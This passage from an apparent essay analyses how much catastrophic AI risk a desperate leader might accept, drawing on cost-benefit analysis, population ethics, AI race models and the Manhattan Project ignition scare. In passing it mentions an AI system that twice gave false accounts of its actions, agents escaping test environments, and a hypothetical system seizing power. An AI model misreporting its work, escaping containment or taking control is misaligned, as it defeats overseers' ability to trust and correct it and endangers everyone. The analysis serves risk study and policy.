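Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion using the cost-benefit method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity goes extinct. From published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such an event in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

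They then propose precautions costing less than 400 billion dollars over ten years and assume that these would cut the risk of global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save at least 181,500 of 330 million American lives on average, worth 1.27 trillion dollars at 7 million dollars each. Because the benefit may come only at the end of the decade, they discount it at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate the agencies use, which leaves 646 billion dollars. About 80 per cent of that goes to people already alive, so the precautions would be worth their cost even without counting the unborn.

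The tenth of a percentage point is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend by saying that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like this one. Though the claim sounds modest, a sceptic who thinks the whole risk from AI is a fraction of their estimate would not accept the AI part of it.

The method can also put a dollar value on added risk. At their lowest value for a life, each extra percentage point of global catastrophic risk costs Americans about 12.7 trillion dollars before discounting. A foreign leader who added that risk would impose the cost on Americans without paying any of it. Multiplying this figure by 35 would not reliably price the president's limit, because what people pay to avoid small risks is a poor guide to what they would pay to avoid a one-in-three chance of death.

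### A limit on each decision

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI, and he gave his own as 2 per cent. Häggström, who reports the proposal, notes that some will find this shockingly large, since it amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson argues that humanity faces many other threats without advanced AI, and that the hope of AI rescuing us from them is worth a 2 per cent risk of extinction.

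That defence and its number apply to AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against using them for each release separately. If a company may take a 2 per cent risk of extinction with one model, it may take the same risk with the next, and so may its competitors. After 35 such decisions, the chance of survival is 0.98^35, or about 49 per cent. To keep the total risk at 2 per cent over 35 decisions, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700.

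The sum assumes that the risks are independent, but they may not be. If the 2 per cent mostly reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a common training method produces systems that turn on their users, then several safe releases are evidence that it does not, and the total stays closer to 2 per cent. This holds only while the systems resemble each other, because a more capable model, or one with more authority, brings risks that the earlier releases did not test.

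The tolerated risk c* is also a limit for a single decision. A president who took a 35 per cent risk, survived it and took the same risk in his next crisis would have exposed everyone to a total risk of about 58 per cent. The formula does not lower a leader's limit to account for risks he has already taken, and leaders may gamble repeatedly, as Germany's did in the First World War.

### People who would never be born

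The British philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. If we count only people now alive, they are right, because with today's population of about 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second only 80 million more.

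Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and a civilisation that began a few thousand years ago might continue for a billion, but extinction would end that possibility.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could still live. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, the total is 10¹⁶, or 1.25 million times the present population. When Häggström repeats his earlier calculation with this figure, the expected loss from the one-in-a-million risk rises from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. Bostrom also gives far higher estimates that involve settling other galaxies or running minds on computers.

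The estimate of 10¹⁶ assumes that humanity would otherwise last the full billion years. David Thorstad, a critic of arguments from the far future, challenged this assumption in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If humanity has even a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year from other causes, it will last about a thousand years on average. Bostrom's assumptions imply about 10 million births a year, so the expected future contains 10 billion people, not much more than the number alive today. Defenders of the larger figure reply that the danger may be concentrated in the next few centuries and fall sharply afterwards. They could be right, but this is a prediction about the distant future, and most of the 10¹⁶ depends on it.

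Discounting also makes the future count for less. The American agencies that Shulman and Thornley describe reduce the value of future costs and benefits by 2 to 7 per cent for each year of delay. At 2 per cent, Bostrom's 10 million births a year for a billion years are worth the same as 500 million lives today.

Part of the justification for discounting is that money not spent now can earn a return. That is a sound reason to discount money, but it doesn't show that a death in a hundred years matters less than one tomorrow. The other part is that people prefer to have good things sooner. Applied to other people's lives at 2 per cent a year, this preference implies that one death today is as bad as 400 million deaths a thousand years from now. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, the mathematician who helped found this branch of economics, rejected this kind of discounting as ethically indefensible.

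The argument so far assumes that the lives of future people can be added up like those of the living. Parfit himself found a difficulty with this assumption, the non-identity problem. Suppose the president's AI system disempowers humanity, and a woman is born under its rule in 2090. Her parents would never have met in a free world, so she would not have existed if the president had refused the gamble. If her life is worth living, the gamble did not make her worse off, yet it seems to have done something terrible to her generation.

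Parfit concluded that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person. Other philosophers say that the woman can be wronged without being made worse off, just as a child born into slavery is wronged even if her parents would never have met without slavery. On either view, the woman's loss of freedom counts against the gamble.

After an extinction, the people whose births the president prevented never exist, so there is nobody whose rights were violated and who could complain. The remaining question is whether a world with more good lives in it is better for that reason alone.

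People who hold person-affecting views say no. They think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists, or who will exist whatever is decided. Jan Narveson, an early defender, described the attitude as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Ordinary judgement seems to support him, since few people think a couple do wrong by staying childless, even if their child would have had a wonderful life.

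The philosopher John Broome showed that neutrality about creating people is hard to defend. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life, the same child with a much better life, or no child. If both ways of having the child are exactly as good as having no child, then they must be as good as each other, which is false. A defender of neutrality has to give up the idea that "neutral" means "equally good" and say that the options cannot be fully compared.

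The opposite view, that the best world is the one with the greatest total well-being, implies that an enormous population of people with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion and never found a theory of population that satisfied him.

Even on person-affecting views, the future matters to the president's decision. If his system waits twenty years before it seizes power, about 2.6 billion people would be born in the meantime at present rates, and they would be victims like anyone else. Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives also see a strong reason not to create miserable ones, so for them a future of suffering under an AI system counts fully. The living also have an interest in what happens after they die. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what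 people do, from cancer research to raising children, would lose its point for them if they knew that humanity would end shortly after their deaths.

### Small probabilities and vast stakes

Even someone who fully values future lives may distrust multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number of lives. Häggström gives a chance of 1 in 10³⁰ as an example of a risk too small to worry about, and points out that a person crossing the street probably runs a greater risk of setting off events that end in global disaster. With the largest of Bostrom's population estimates, even a chance of 1 in 10³⁰ comes to trillions of expected deaths, so by this reasoning nobody should cross a street.

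The difficulty resembles Pascal's Wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any doubt that God exists. If a large enough stake can outweigh any improbability, whoever claims the largest stake decides what everyone should do.

Ignoring probabilities below some threshold is one remedy, but it has the same flaw as a 2 per cent limit, because many small risks that each fall below the threshold can add up to a large one. Häggström thinks 8,000 expected deaths deserve very serious weight, but he leaves open whether they are enough on their own to forbid a one-in-a-million risk. He has also come to regard arguments about people in the distant future as an impractical detour when AI threatens people alive now.

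Shulman and Thornley object to the same argument on political grounds. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies. Voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much for the long-term future, and that a democracy could adopt it.

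Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, faced a small probability of total loss. Some of them worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them judged this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The people who ordered the test in July 1945 went ahead without knowing what scientists know now, that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

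Those physicists had calculations that pointed strongly towards safety, whereas the president's director cannot explain why her system twice gave a false account of what it had done. The puzzles about tiny probabilities do not apply to a 35 per cent risk, or even to a 1 per cent risk, which people treat as serious in every other part of life.

### Where the views agree

The table uses the earlier case in which defeat would kill one in twenty of the president's citizens. It shows the highest risk of extinction at which the gamble would save at least as many lives as it loses, depending on whose lives count.

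| Whose lives count | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| The president's nine million citizens | 1 in 54 (1.8%) |
| Everyone alive | 1 in 51,000 |
| Everyone alive, plus future people discounted at 2% a year | 1 in 54,000 |
| Everyone alive, plus future people, if humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out anyway | 1 in 114,000 |
| Everyone alive, plus 10¹⁶ future people | 1 in 63 billion |

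On all of these views, a 35 per cent risk is far too high, and so is the 3 per cent from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. A 1 per cent risk is acceptable only if the president gives no weight to anyone outside his country. If occupation is as bad as death for all his citizens, the highest acceptable risk when counting everyone alive rises to 1 in 2,500, still far below 1 per cent.

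Refusing would be harder to defend if the enemy's victory were a danger to everyone, for instance because the enemy would then deploy a worse system. Aaronson's reasoning about other threats would apply, and the president would have to weigh one risk of catastrophe against another instead of against a local defeat. He would have a strong motive to believe he was in this situation.

Whether future people count morally affects the decision mainly when the risk is below about 1 in 51,000. At 1 in a million, someone who counts only the living could support the gamble, because it would save 157,500 lives against an expected loss of about 8,000. Someone who counts 10¹⁶ future people would reject it. To put the president's decision in that range, the director would have to show that her system's risk is many hundreds of times lower than the 3 per cent in the forecasters' tournament. She has no test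 that could show this, and neither do the companies whose agents got out of their test environments in 2026.

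## How one reckless actor sets the risk for all

Suppose the leader of a neighbouring country is winning the war and keeps her own AI system under tight control, with officers approving each order it gives. Her caution protects nobody if the president's system escapes. When any one system can cause a catastrophe, the danger to everyone depends on the least careful user.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer illustrated it with an island where each resident maintains one stretch of the sea wall, so the lowest stretch determines how well the whole island is protected. He was fairly hopeful about such islands because a resident who neglects his stretch cannot rely on his neighbours' walls to keep his own house dry. The island would do much worse if the resident with the lowest wall were rewarded for it.

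### A contest in loosening control

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) adds such a prize. Two or more players each develop a version of the same risky technology, and each chooses a number x, between 0 and some maximum, that sets how little restraint to impose on it. For AI, x measures how much the system may do without asking. If any player's x reaches a critical level, all of them suffer a catastrophe. The players don't know that level, only F(x), the chance that it is at or below x, so the risk they all face is F of the highest x that anyone has chosen.

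Restraint costs no money in this model, but it makes the technology weaker. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and with two players the first wins with probability

x₁^α/(x₁^α + x₂^α).

The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. When α is close to 0, each player has about an even chance of winning whatever they do. When α is 3, a player whose system has twice as much freedom as the rival's wins eight times out of nine. A player scores −1 for a catastrophe, 0 for losing without a catastrophe and π for winning, where π is the same prize ratio as in the leader's formula.

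Suppose the neighbour gives her system less freedom than the president gives his. The danger depends on his choice alone, so she can loosen her controls to his level without adding any risk, and her chance of winning goes up. She gains from doing this however little she cares about winning. In equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no player would want to change alone, all the players therefore end up at the same level. (Polborn leaves aside equilibria in which players choose at random.)

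Going beyond the common level adds risk, and the player with the highest π is the most tempted to do it. The common level is stable only if this player has nothing to gain by going further, however much the others fear a catastrophe.

Polborn works out a case in which the risk rises in proportion to x, so that F(x) = γx, where γ is the danger that each unit of freedom adds. With N players, the lowest risk at which they can settle is

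γx = [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]⁻¹,

where π is the highest prize ratio among them. The formula comes from balancing a small gain against a small loss. With two players and α = 3, a player who loosens control by 1 per cent gains about 0.75 points of winning chance, which is worth something only if there is no catastrophe. The risk meanwhile goes up by 1 per cent of its current value, and a catastrophe would cost the player the half-chance of the prize as well as the fall from losing to catastrophe. The two balance when

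0.75π(1 − F) = F(1 + π/2).

For π = 1, this gives F = 1/3. The table shows the results for other prize ratios, and for a third rival.

| Highest prize ratio among the players | Risk with two rivals | Risk with three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 56% | 61% |

The leader with the highest prize ratio, π, sets the risk for everyone, and facing ruin raises a leader's π. The president, who expects to be shot, has a π of 1 at k = 1, and of 10 if he minds a catastrophe only a tenth as much. If both leaders could expect to retire after a defeat, each would have the ratio of 0.25 worked out earlier, and the risk would be 14 per cent.

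The players gain nothing from this danger, because each would still have an even chance of winning if both kept their systems at a completely safe level.

Polborn's most surprising result is that the risk is highest with two rivals. Most shared harms get worse as people are added, because each person bears less of the damage. Here a catastrophe kills a player however many others die with him, and a slight loosening is less likely to decide a contest among many. But Polborn proves the result only for prize ratios up to 1. With a large prize, a different effect dominates. Each extra rival reduces a player's chance of winning, so he has less to lose in a catastrophe. In the bottom row of the table, the risk rises when a third rival joins, so the result is least reliable when one player is desperate.

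The danger per unit of freedom, γ, does not affect the risk in the formula. If researchers made the technology half as dangerous at every level of freedom, the players would give their systems twice as much freedom and the risk of catastrophe would stay the same. The formula applies only if the risk from an unrestrained system is at least as high as the risk given by the formula. Below that level, the players have no restraints left to remove, so further safety research reduces the risk. For example, if an unrestrained system had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, two leaders with π = 1 would remove every control and the risk would be 20 per cent.

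The figures in the table are also the best the players can hope for. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because once one player drops every restraint, the other only weakens his own side by keeping his. With two players and a proportional risk, every level of recklessness in between is also stable. Polborn cites Hirshleifer's view that players in weakest-link games would naturally settle on the best equilibrium. Allies who talk to each other might, but two governments at war have little reason to expect restraint from each other.

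A high α can do as much damage as desperation. With α = 30, two cautious leaders with a prize ratio of 0.1 reach a risk of 42 per cent. Polborn shows that, however small the prize, no leader shows any restraint once α is high enough.

### How recklessness spreads to a careful rival

In a hypothetical example, two careful leaders, each with a prize ratio of 0.1, have settled at a risk of 6.7 per cent. A coup then replaces one of them with a man who will be shot if he loses and whose prize ratio is 1. If the other leader does nothing, his best choice is to loosen his controls until the risk is about 13 per cent, which gives him an 89 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. She can match him and restore her even chance without raising the risk further. He then goes to about 21 per cent, she matches him again, and this continues until the risk reaches 33 per cent, where they both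 stop.

His desperation alone would have doubled the risk, and her response multiplies it by another two and a half. If she could commit to her original controls, she would probably lose, but her own expected score would rise from −0.30 to about −0.12. In Polborn's model she cannot commit, because the players choose at the same time and she always gains by catching up.

The model may exaggerate this spread because it assumes that the players use the same technology with one common critical level, so that if the most reckless player's system is safe, all the others are too. But two laboratories may train their systems by different methods, and each system could fail for its own reasons. Suppose the two risks are independent and the president's system carries a 33 per cent risk. If hers stays at 6.7 per cent, the total is 38 per cent, but if she matches him, it is 56 per cent. Her restraint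 then protects people, including herself, which gives her some reason to keep it. Even with that restraint, the total is higher than the 33 per cent risk from his system alone.

Polborn also gives every player the same starting strength, but a leader who is winning her war with ordinary weapons may not need to match the president's gamble. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study races in which one side is ahead. Each side can use the technology now or wait and learn more about it. They compare this to a footrace, in which a runner who is far behind gives up and runners who are neck and neck don't risk cheating if they might be caught. The dangerous runner is close enough to win, but only by cheating.

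In Stafford and colleagues' model, a trailing state cuts corners when it is fairly capable and losing is nearly as bad for it as a disaster. The president meets both conditions if his laboratory is good, and he also has no time to wait and learn. His gamble may push the leading state to act sooner, partly to prevent him from causing the disaster. Stafford and colleagues assume that both sides would rather lose than suffer a disaster, so their model doesn't cover a leader to whom the two are the same (k = 0 and r = 0). Such a leader would have no reason to give up even if he were far behind.

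Stafford and colleagues find a stronger version of the effect that cancelled γ. In one example, both sides always use the most powerful version they can build if each use carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the trailing side holds back, and above 20 per cent the leading side does too. A safety improvement that cut the risk of each use from 21 to 16 per cent would lead both sides to use their most powerful versions, which could make a disaster more likely overall.

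### When only the winner's system is dangerous

In the best-known model of an AI race, the danger comes instead from teams giving up safety to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

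A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is called enmity. An enmity of e corresponds to a prize ratio of e/(1 − e), so an enmity of 0.5 is a prize ratio of 1. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster and the prize ratio is infinite. As in Polborn's model, more enmity never makes the race safer.

The two models differ on whether a reckless actor must win to endanger everyone. In the first, if no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the risk is 1 − µ/(en), where n is the number of teams. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take no risk, but four teams take a 50 per cent risk. A team that cuts safety adds danger only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are many, so each has less to fear from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player can destroy everyone even if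 he would have lost the contest. That is closer to the president's situation, since a system with authority over an army could escape whether or not it was winning the war.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about the teams' capabilities could make a race more dangerous. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each also knows its rival's. Teams that discover they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead.

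Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) shows that this result depends on assuming the highest score always wins. Their model includes luck, so the weaker state sometimes wins. When luck matters a lot, states gain little by cutting safety, and those that can see they are far apart compete less. In their main example, sharing information makes the race safer unless small leads are highly decisive.

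In the American missile programme of the late 1950s, a false belief about a rival had the same effect as a dangerous rival. The US Air Force believed in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead, partly because Soviet leaders boasted that it was, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, against 40 of its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then drop the assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous and make overall safety a weighted average of both states' efforts. Part of the benefit of each state's care now goes to its rival if the rival wins, so each takes less care. They call this a public-good effect. An early draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), called it moral hazard, the economists' term for carelessness by people who do not bear all its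 consequences. If both states' efforts count equally, each state regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster, and neither knows its own strength, they may invest only half as much in safety as they would if only the winner's effort mattered.

If the risk depends on the average care states take, rather than on the least careful state alone, a careful state still gains a little from its extra care. Recklessness spreads here too, though less completely. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, and find that a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. They base this assumption on democracies' greater efforts to limit casualties in war, which is thin evidence about how a particular ruler would weigh human extinction. But the result requires only that one side mind a disaster less than the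 other for some reason, such as its president facing a firing squad.

### When the catastrophe drops out of the decision

In all of these models, players who dread a catastrophe more take less risk. Tan argues that in a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, the size of the catastrophe may make no difference. He considers two states that could each deploy first. Let q be the chance that the system is safe, V the value of winning, D the loss from a catastrophe and I the cost of deployment. If the loser gets nothing, deploying first is worth

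qV − (1 − q)D − I.

Letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − q)D, because the rival's system would be just as dangerous. The difference between acting and waiting is qV − I, which does not depend on D because a state that waits faces the same risk of catastrophe as one that acts.

With q = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 100, a state prefers to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 1.25, but it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region, in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If D rises to 1,000, the upper threshold rises to about 251 while the lower one stays at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait.

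In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe cancels out of a state's decision only if the rival would go ahead at the same level of risk when that state holds back. Tan's players can choose only who triggers the catastrophe, whereas Polborn's can raise the total danger, so the size of the catastrophe still restrains them. Tan limits his claim to a race already under way, and acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found stable cooperation in a model where states decide beforehand whether to race.

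A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, similarly argues that states are not bound to race. It compares their choice to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will chase a rabbit if he doubts that the other will stay. Each of two states can build a superintelligence or pause. If the other side pauses, building is worth the risk only when the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of a catastrophe. For a state that thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10 per cent. Above the limit, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does. But if the other side builds, pausing guarantees defeat, and Tan's cancellation returns. Whether states race then depends heavily on what each can verify about the other.

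In the essay, a pause holds because both states can live with the status quo, which has a payoff of zero. The president cannot, because under a pause he will be shot in five weeks. If his AI system is certain to win unless it causes a catastrophe, and he wants to avoid catastrophe as much as he wants to live (k = 1), he would break the agreement at any risk of catastrophe below 50 per cent. A treaty that two secure governments would keep without enforcement may therefore fail as soon as one of them is about to lose power.

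However, Tan's argument excuses the president less than it seems to. His neighbour is winning with ordinary forces and may not want to give an AI control of her army. If he doesn't use one, the danger from AI may be close to zero, so he can't treat that danger as the same whatever he decides.

### Good intentions and the unilateralist's curse

Even governments that want only what is best for everyone can produce a reckless result. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group in which each member can take an action that affects all the others. If each relies on its own judgement, the action happens more often than it should, because only one member has to overestimate its value.

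Suppose five governments each have a powerful AI system and agree that nobody should use one if the risk of catastrophe is above 5 per cent. The true risk is 20 per cent, but none of them knows that. Each relies on its own scientists, whose estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 40 per cent. A single government would go ahead one time in eight. With five governments, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or 49 per cent. If they decided by majority vote, the chance of going ahead would be less than 2 per cent.

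If one of the five is the president, he will accept risks up to 35 per cent. His scientists' estimate falls below that limit seven times in eight. The chance that at least one of the five goes ahead is then 93 per cent, and the other four governments' caution has almost no effect on it.

The curse is weaker when the governments make the same mistakes. If all five relied on the same published tests, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would fall back towards one in eight. Secrecy makes the curse stronger, because governments that hide their results cannot correct each other's errors.

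Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares the problem with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. A sensible bidder allows for this and bids less. Similarly, a government that finds itself the only one willing to use such a system should doubt its own estimate. But this advice works only on those who would hold back if they knew the true risk, and the president would use the system even if he knew the risk was exactly 20 per cent.

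Leaders can also convince themselves that they are the safest ones to deploy AI. Tan calls the resulting incentive a saviour premium. Suppose again that D = 100 and I = 1, and that a state thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. By its own estimate, going first reduces the expected loss by 10, which is ten times the cost of deployment, so it would go first even if the prize were worthless. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger this motive becomes. Both sides can believe that their own system is safer, but at least one of them must be wrong.

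The published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), recommends discouraging members of a group from acting alone in such cases. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, suggests deciding as a group or habitually deferring to others, and cites the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of the harm one actor can do. Critics answer that lone actors have also done much good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

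A general rule of conformity would have held back many reformers and inventors. That is a fair objection to such a rule, but it has less force here. Societies have recovered from most bad ideas that one person was free to try, so the benefits of the good ideas could make up for the harm, but nobody would recover from human extinction.

### Bystanders and players who can be stopped

In Polborn's model, everyone who can die in the catastrophe is also competing for the prize. We can add a bystander, who faces the danger but cannot win the prize, by giving her a prize ratio of 0 and no decision to make. Her expected score is then −F, where F is the probability of catastrophe. When the two rivals have a prize ratio of 1, each expects a score of 0, the same as losing with no catastrophe, while she expects −0.33. When their prize ratio is 10, each expects 1.67 and can think the contest well worth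 its danger, but she expects −0.56.

Stafford and colleagues mention that technological races endanger the citizens of neutral countries, and Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate the risk from a neutral observer's perspective. But neutral parties take no actions in either model, and their existence doesn't affect the players' choices.

The race models also give no one a way to stop a player, because each state can only choose its own level of safety in response to the others. Real governments can bomb a laboratory, cut off its supply of chips or offer its owner a deal, and his own officers can refuse to switch the system on. Stopping a single actor could matter a great deal, because in Polborn's model removing the most reckless player lowers the risk for everyone to the level that the next most reckless would choose.

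Polborn suggests the example of criminal gangs fighting for control of a city. If the violence passes some unknown point, the government cracks down on all of them. The fear of a crackdown restrains the gangs a little, but each still gains from being more violent than the others. The president and his neighbour have no government above them, and a catastrophe would also harm the people who failed to prevent it.

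An attempt to stop the leader could also make him act sooner. If he learns that a neighbouring country plans to bomb the laboratory on Friday, he has a reason to switch the system on by Thursday, before he loses it.

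## People and states outside the conflict

A farmer on another continent may never hear that the president is considering using his AI system. People in neutral countries during the Second World War likewise didn't know that Manhattan Project physicists were considering whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the nitrogen that makes up most of the air. At a high enough temperature, two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy made nearby nuclei fuse, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

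Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan, where his superior, Arthur Compton, was on holiday. They discussed whether an atomic bomb could explode the air or the sea. Compton recalled in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In a passage quoted in *Trinity Bomb Test* (LaForge, 2025), he added that unless the physicists firmly concluded that atomic bombs could not do this, they "must never be made". This rule is far stricter than the president's, since Compton preferred defeat by the Nazis to any real chance of catastrophe.

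Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, worked through the problem while Oppenheimer was away and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says this result soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer, but that Compton never saw the calculations. If Bethe remembered correctly, Compton, who had set the condition, did not check for himself whether the physicists had met it.

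According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton and Oppenheimer decided by the lake that they needed experiments, but when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, nobody had data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

The best-known calculation, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test. They compared the rate at which hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse with the rate at which it loses energy when electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The burning can sustain itself only if the gain exceeds the loss. They assumed that fusion was much easier than they had reason to expect, and the loss was still larger at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, with the loss about 1.6 times the gain, at a temperature far beyond the reach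 of any bomb they had in mind.

They still could not exclude a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and warned that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experiments to support it. Teller had told his colleague Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

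Later work removed the doubt. Teller had another group repeat the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and the group reached essentially the same answer. Physicists at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, then measured the fusion rates and found them lower than Teller had assumed. One of them recalled that, for security reasons, nobody had told him directly why the government wanted the measurements.

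### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article based on an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that Compton would let the project continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, according to Philip Ball's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* in Nautilus. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. This is probably a slip, since Bethe's published reply to the story also refers to three in a million.

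With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of three in a million meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than died in the war on an average day. Someone who counted only the living could easily have defended that limit if the bomb shortened the war by a day. Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people as well raises the expected loss to 30 billion lives. To set his limit at three in a million, the president would need a k of about 117,000.

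Compton probably never set such a limit. Ball notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "simply impossible", not a matter of probabilities.

Bethe was right about the physics, but the physicists' confidence in 1945 may not have been justified. The project's official historian, David Hawkins, wrote in 1947 that "science and common sense" had ruled ignition out. Decades later he told Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, that before the test the physicists had never confirmed by calculation that the chance of ignition was zero. The Future and Cosmos blog post *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018) quotes this from Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*, along with a second-hand report that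 Fermi thought ignition would take a miracle and put the chance of a miracle at about 10 per cent.

Bethe remembered Fermi joking, to relieve the tension, that he would take bets on the end of the world, so the 10 per cent may also have been a joke. But the historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reprints, thinks Bethe had grown sick of the subject by 1991 and was probably playing down how much concern had remained in 1945. Probably most of the physicists were nearly certain the test was safe but would have had trouble proving it to a sceptical outsider.

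### Who decided

The decision stayed within the project. Future and Cosmos reports that Ellsberg found no record of the scientists ever telling a president about the danger. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, at least knew that they talked about it. In an extract from an oral history on Slashdot, he later recalled being annoyed by Fermi's bets. LaForge claims that Groves had forbidden the test unless the risk was zero, but gives no source.

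Compton once asked Groves whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. In Compton's account, which CERN Courier reprints, Groves replied that mankind came first and challenged him to name an agency that could do more for mankind than the United States. Someone who thinks like this can give full weight to every bystander and still do whatever is best for his own country. Groves's reply is an early form of the belief, described above, that a dangerous technology is safest with one's own side.

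Nobody consulted Sweden or Switzerland, and secrecy kept them from objecting. The 1946 report stayed classified until the 1970s. In an essay reprinted as Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper presumes that ordinary people would have refused an experiment with even a very small chance of destroying the world. She attributes the scientists' willingness largely to their fear of a rival. That fear explains the decisions of 1942 better than it explains the test, which took place two months after Germany surrendered, when the United States was winning the war against Japan. The case therefore shows how a secure government treated a risk that its scientists thought tiny, but it is little guide to what a desperate one would do.

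Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and that Heisenberg gave him no final answer. He described Hitler as "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage and adds that Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by then for practical reasons. Ball agrees that the fear was not what decided this, because the physicists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

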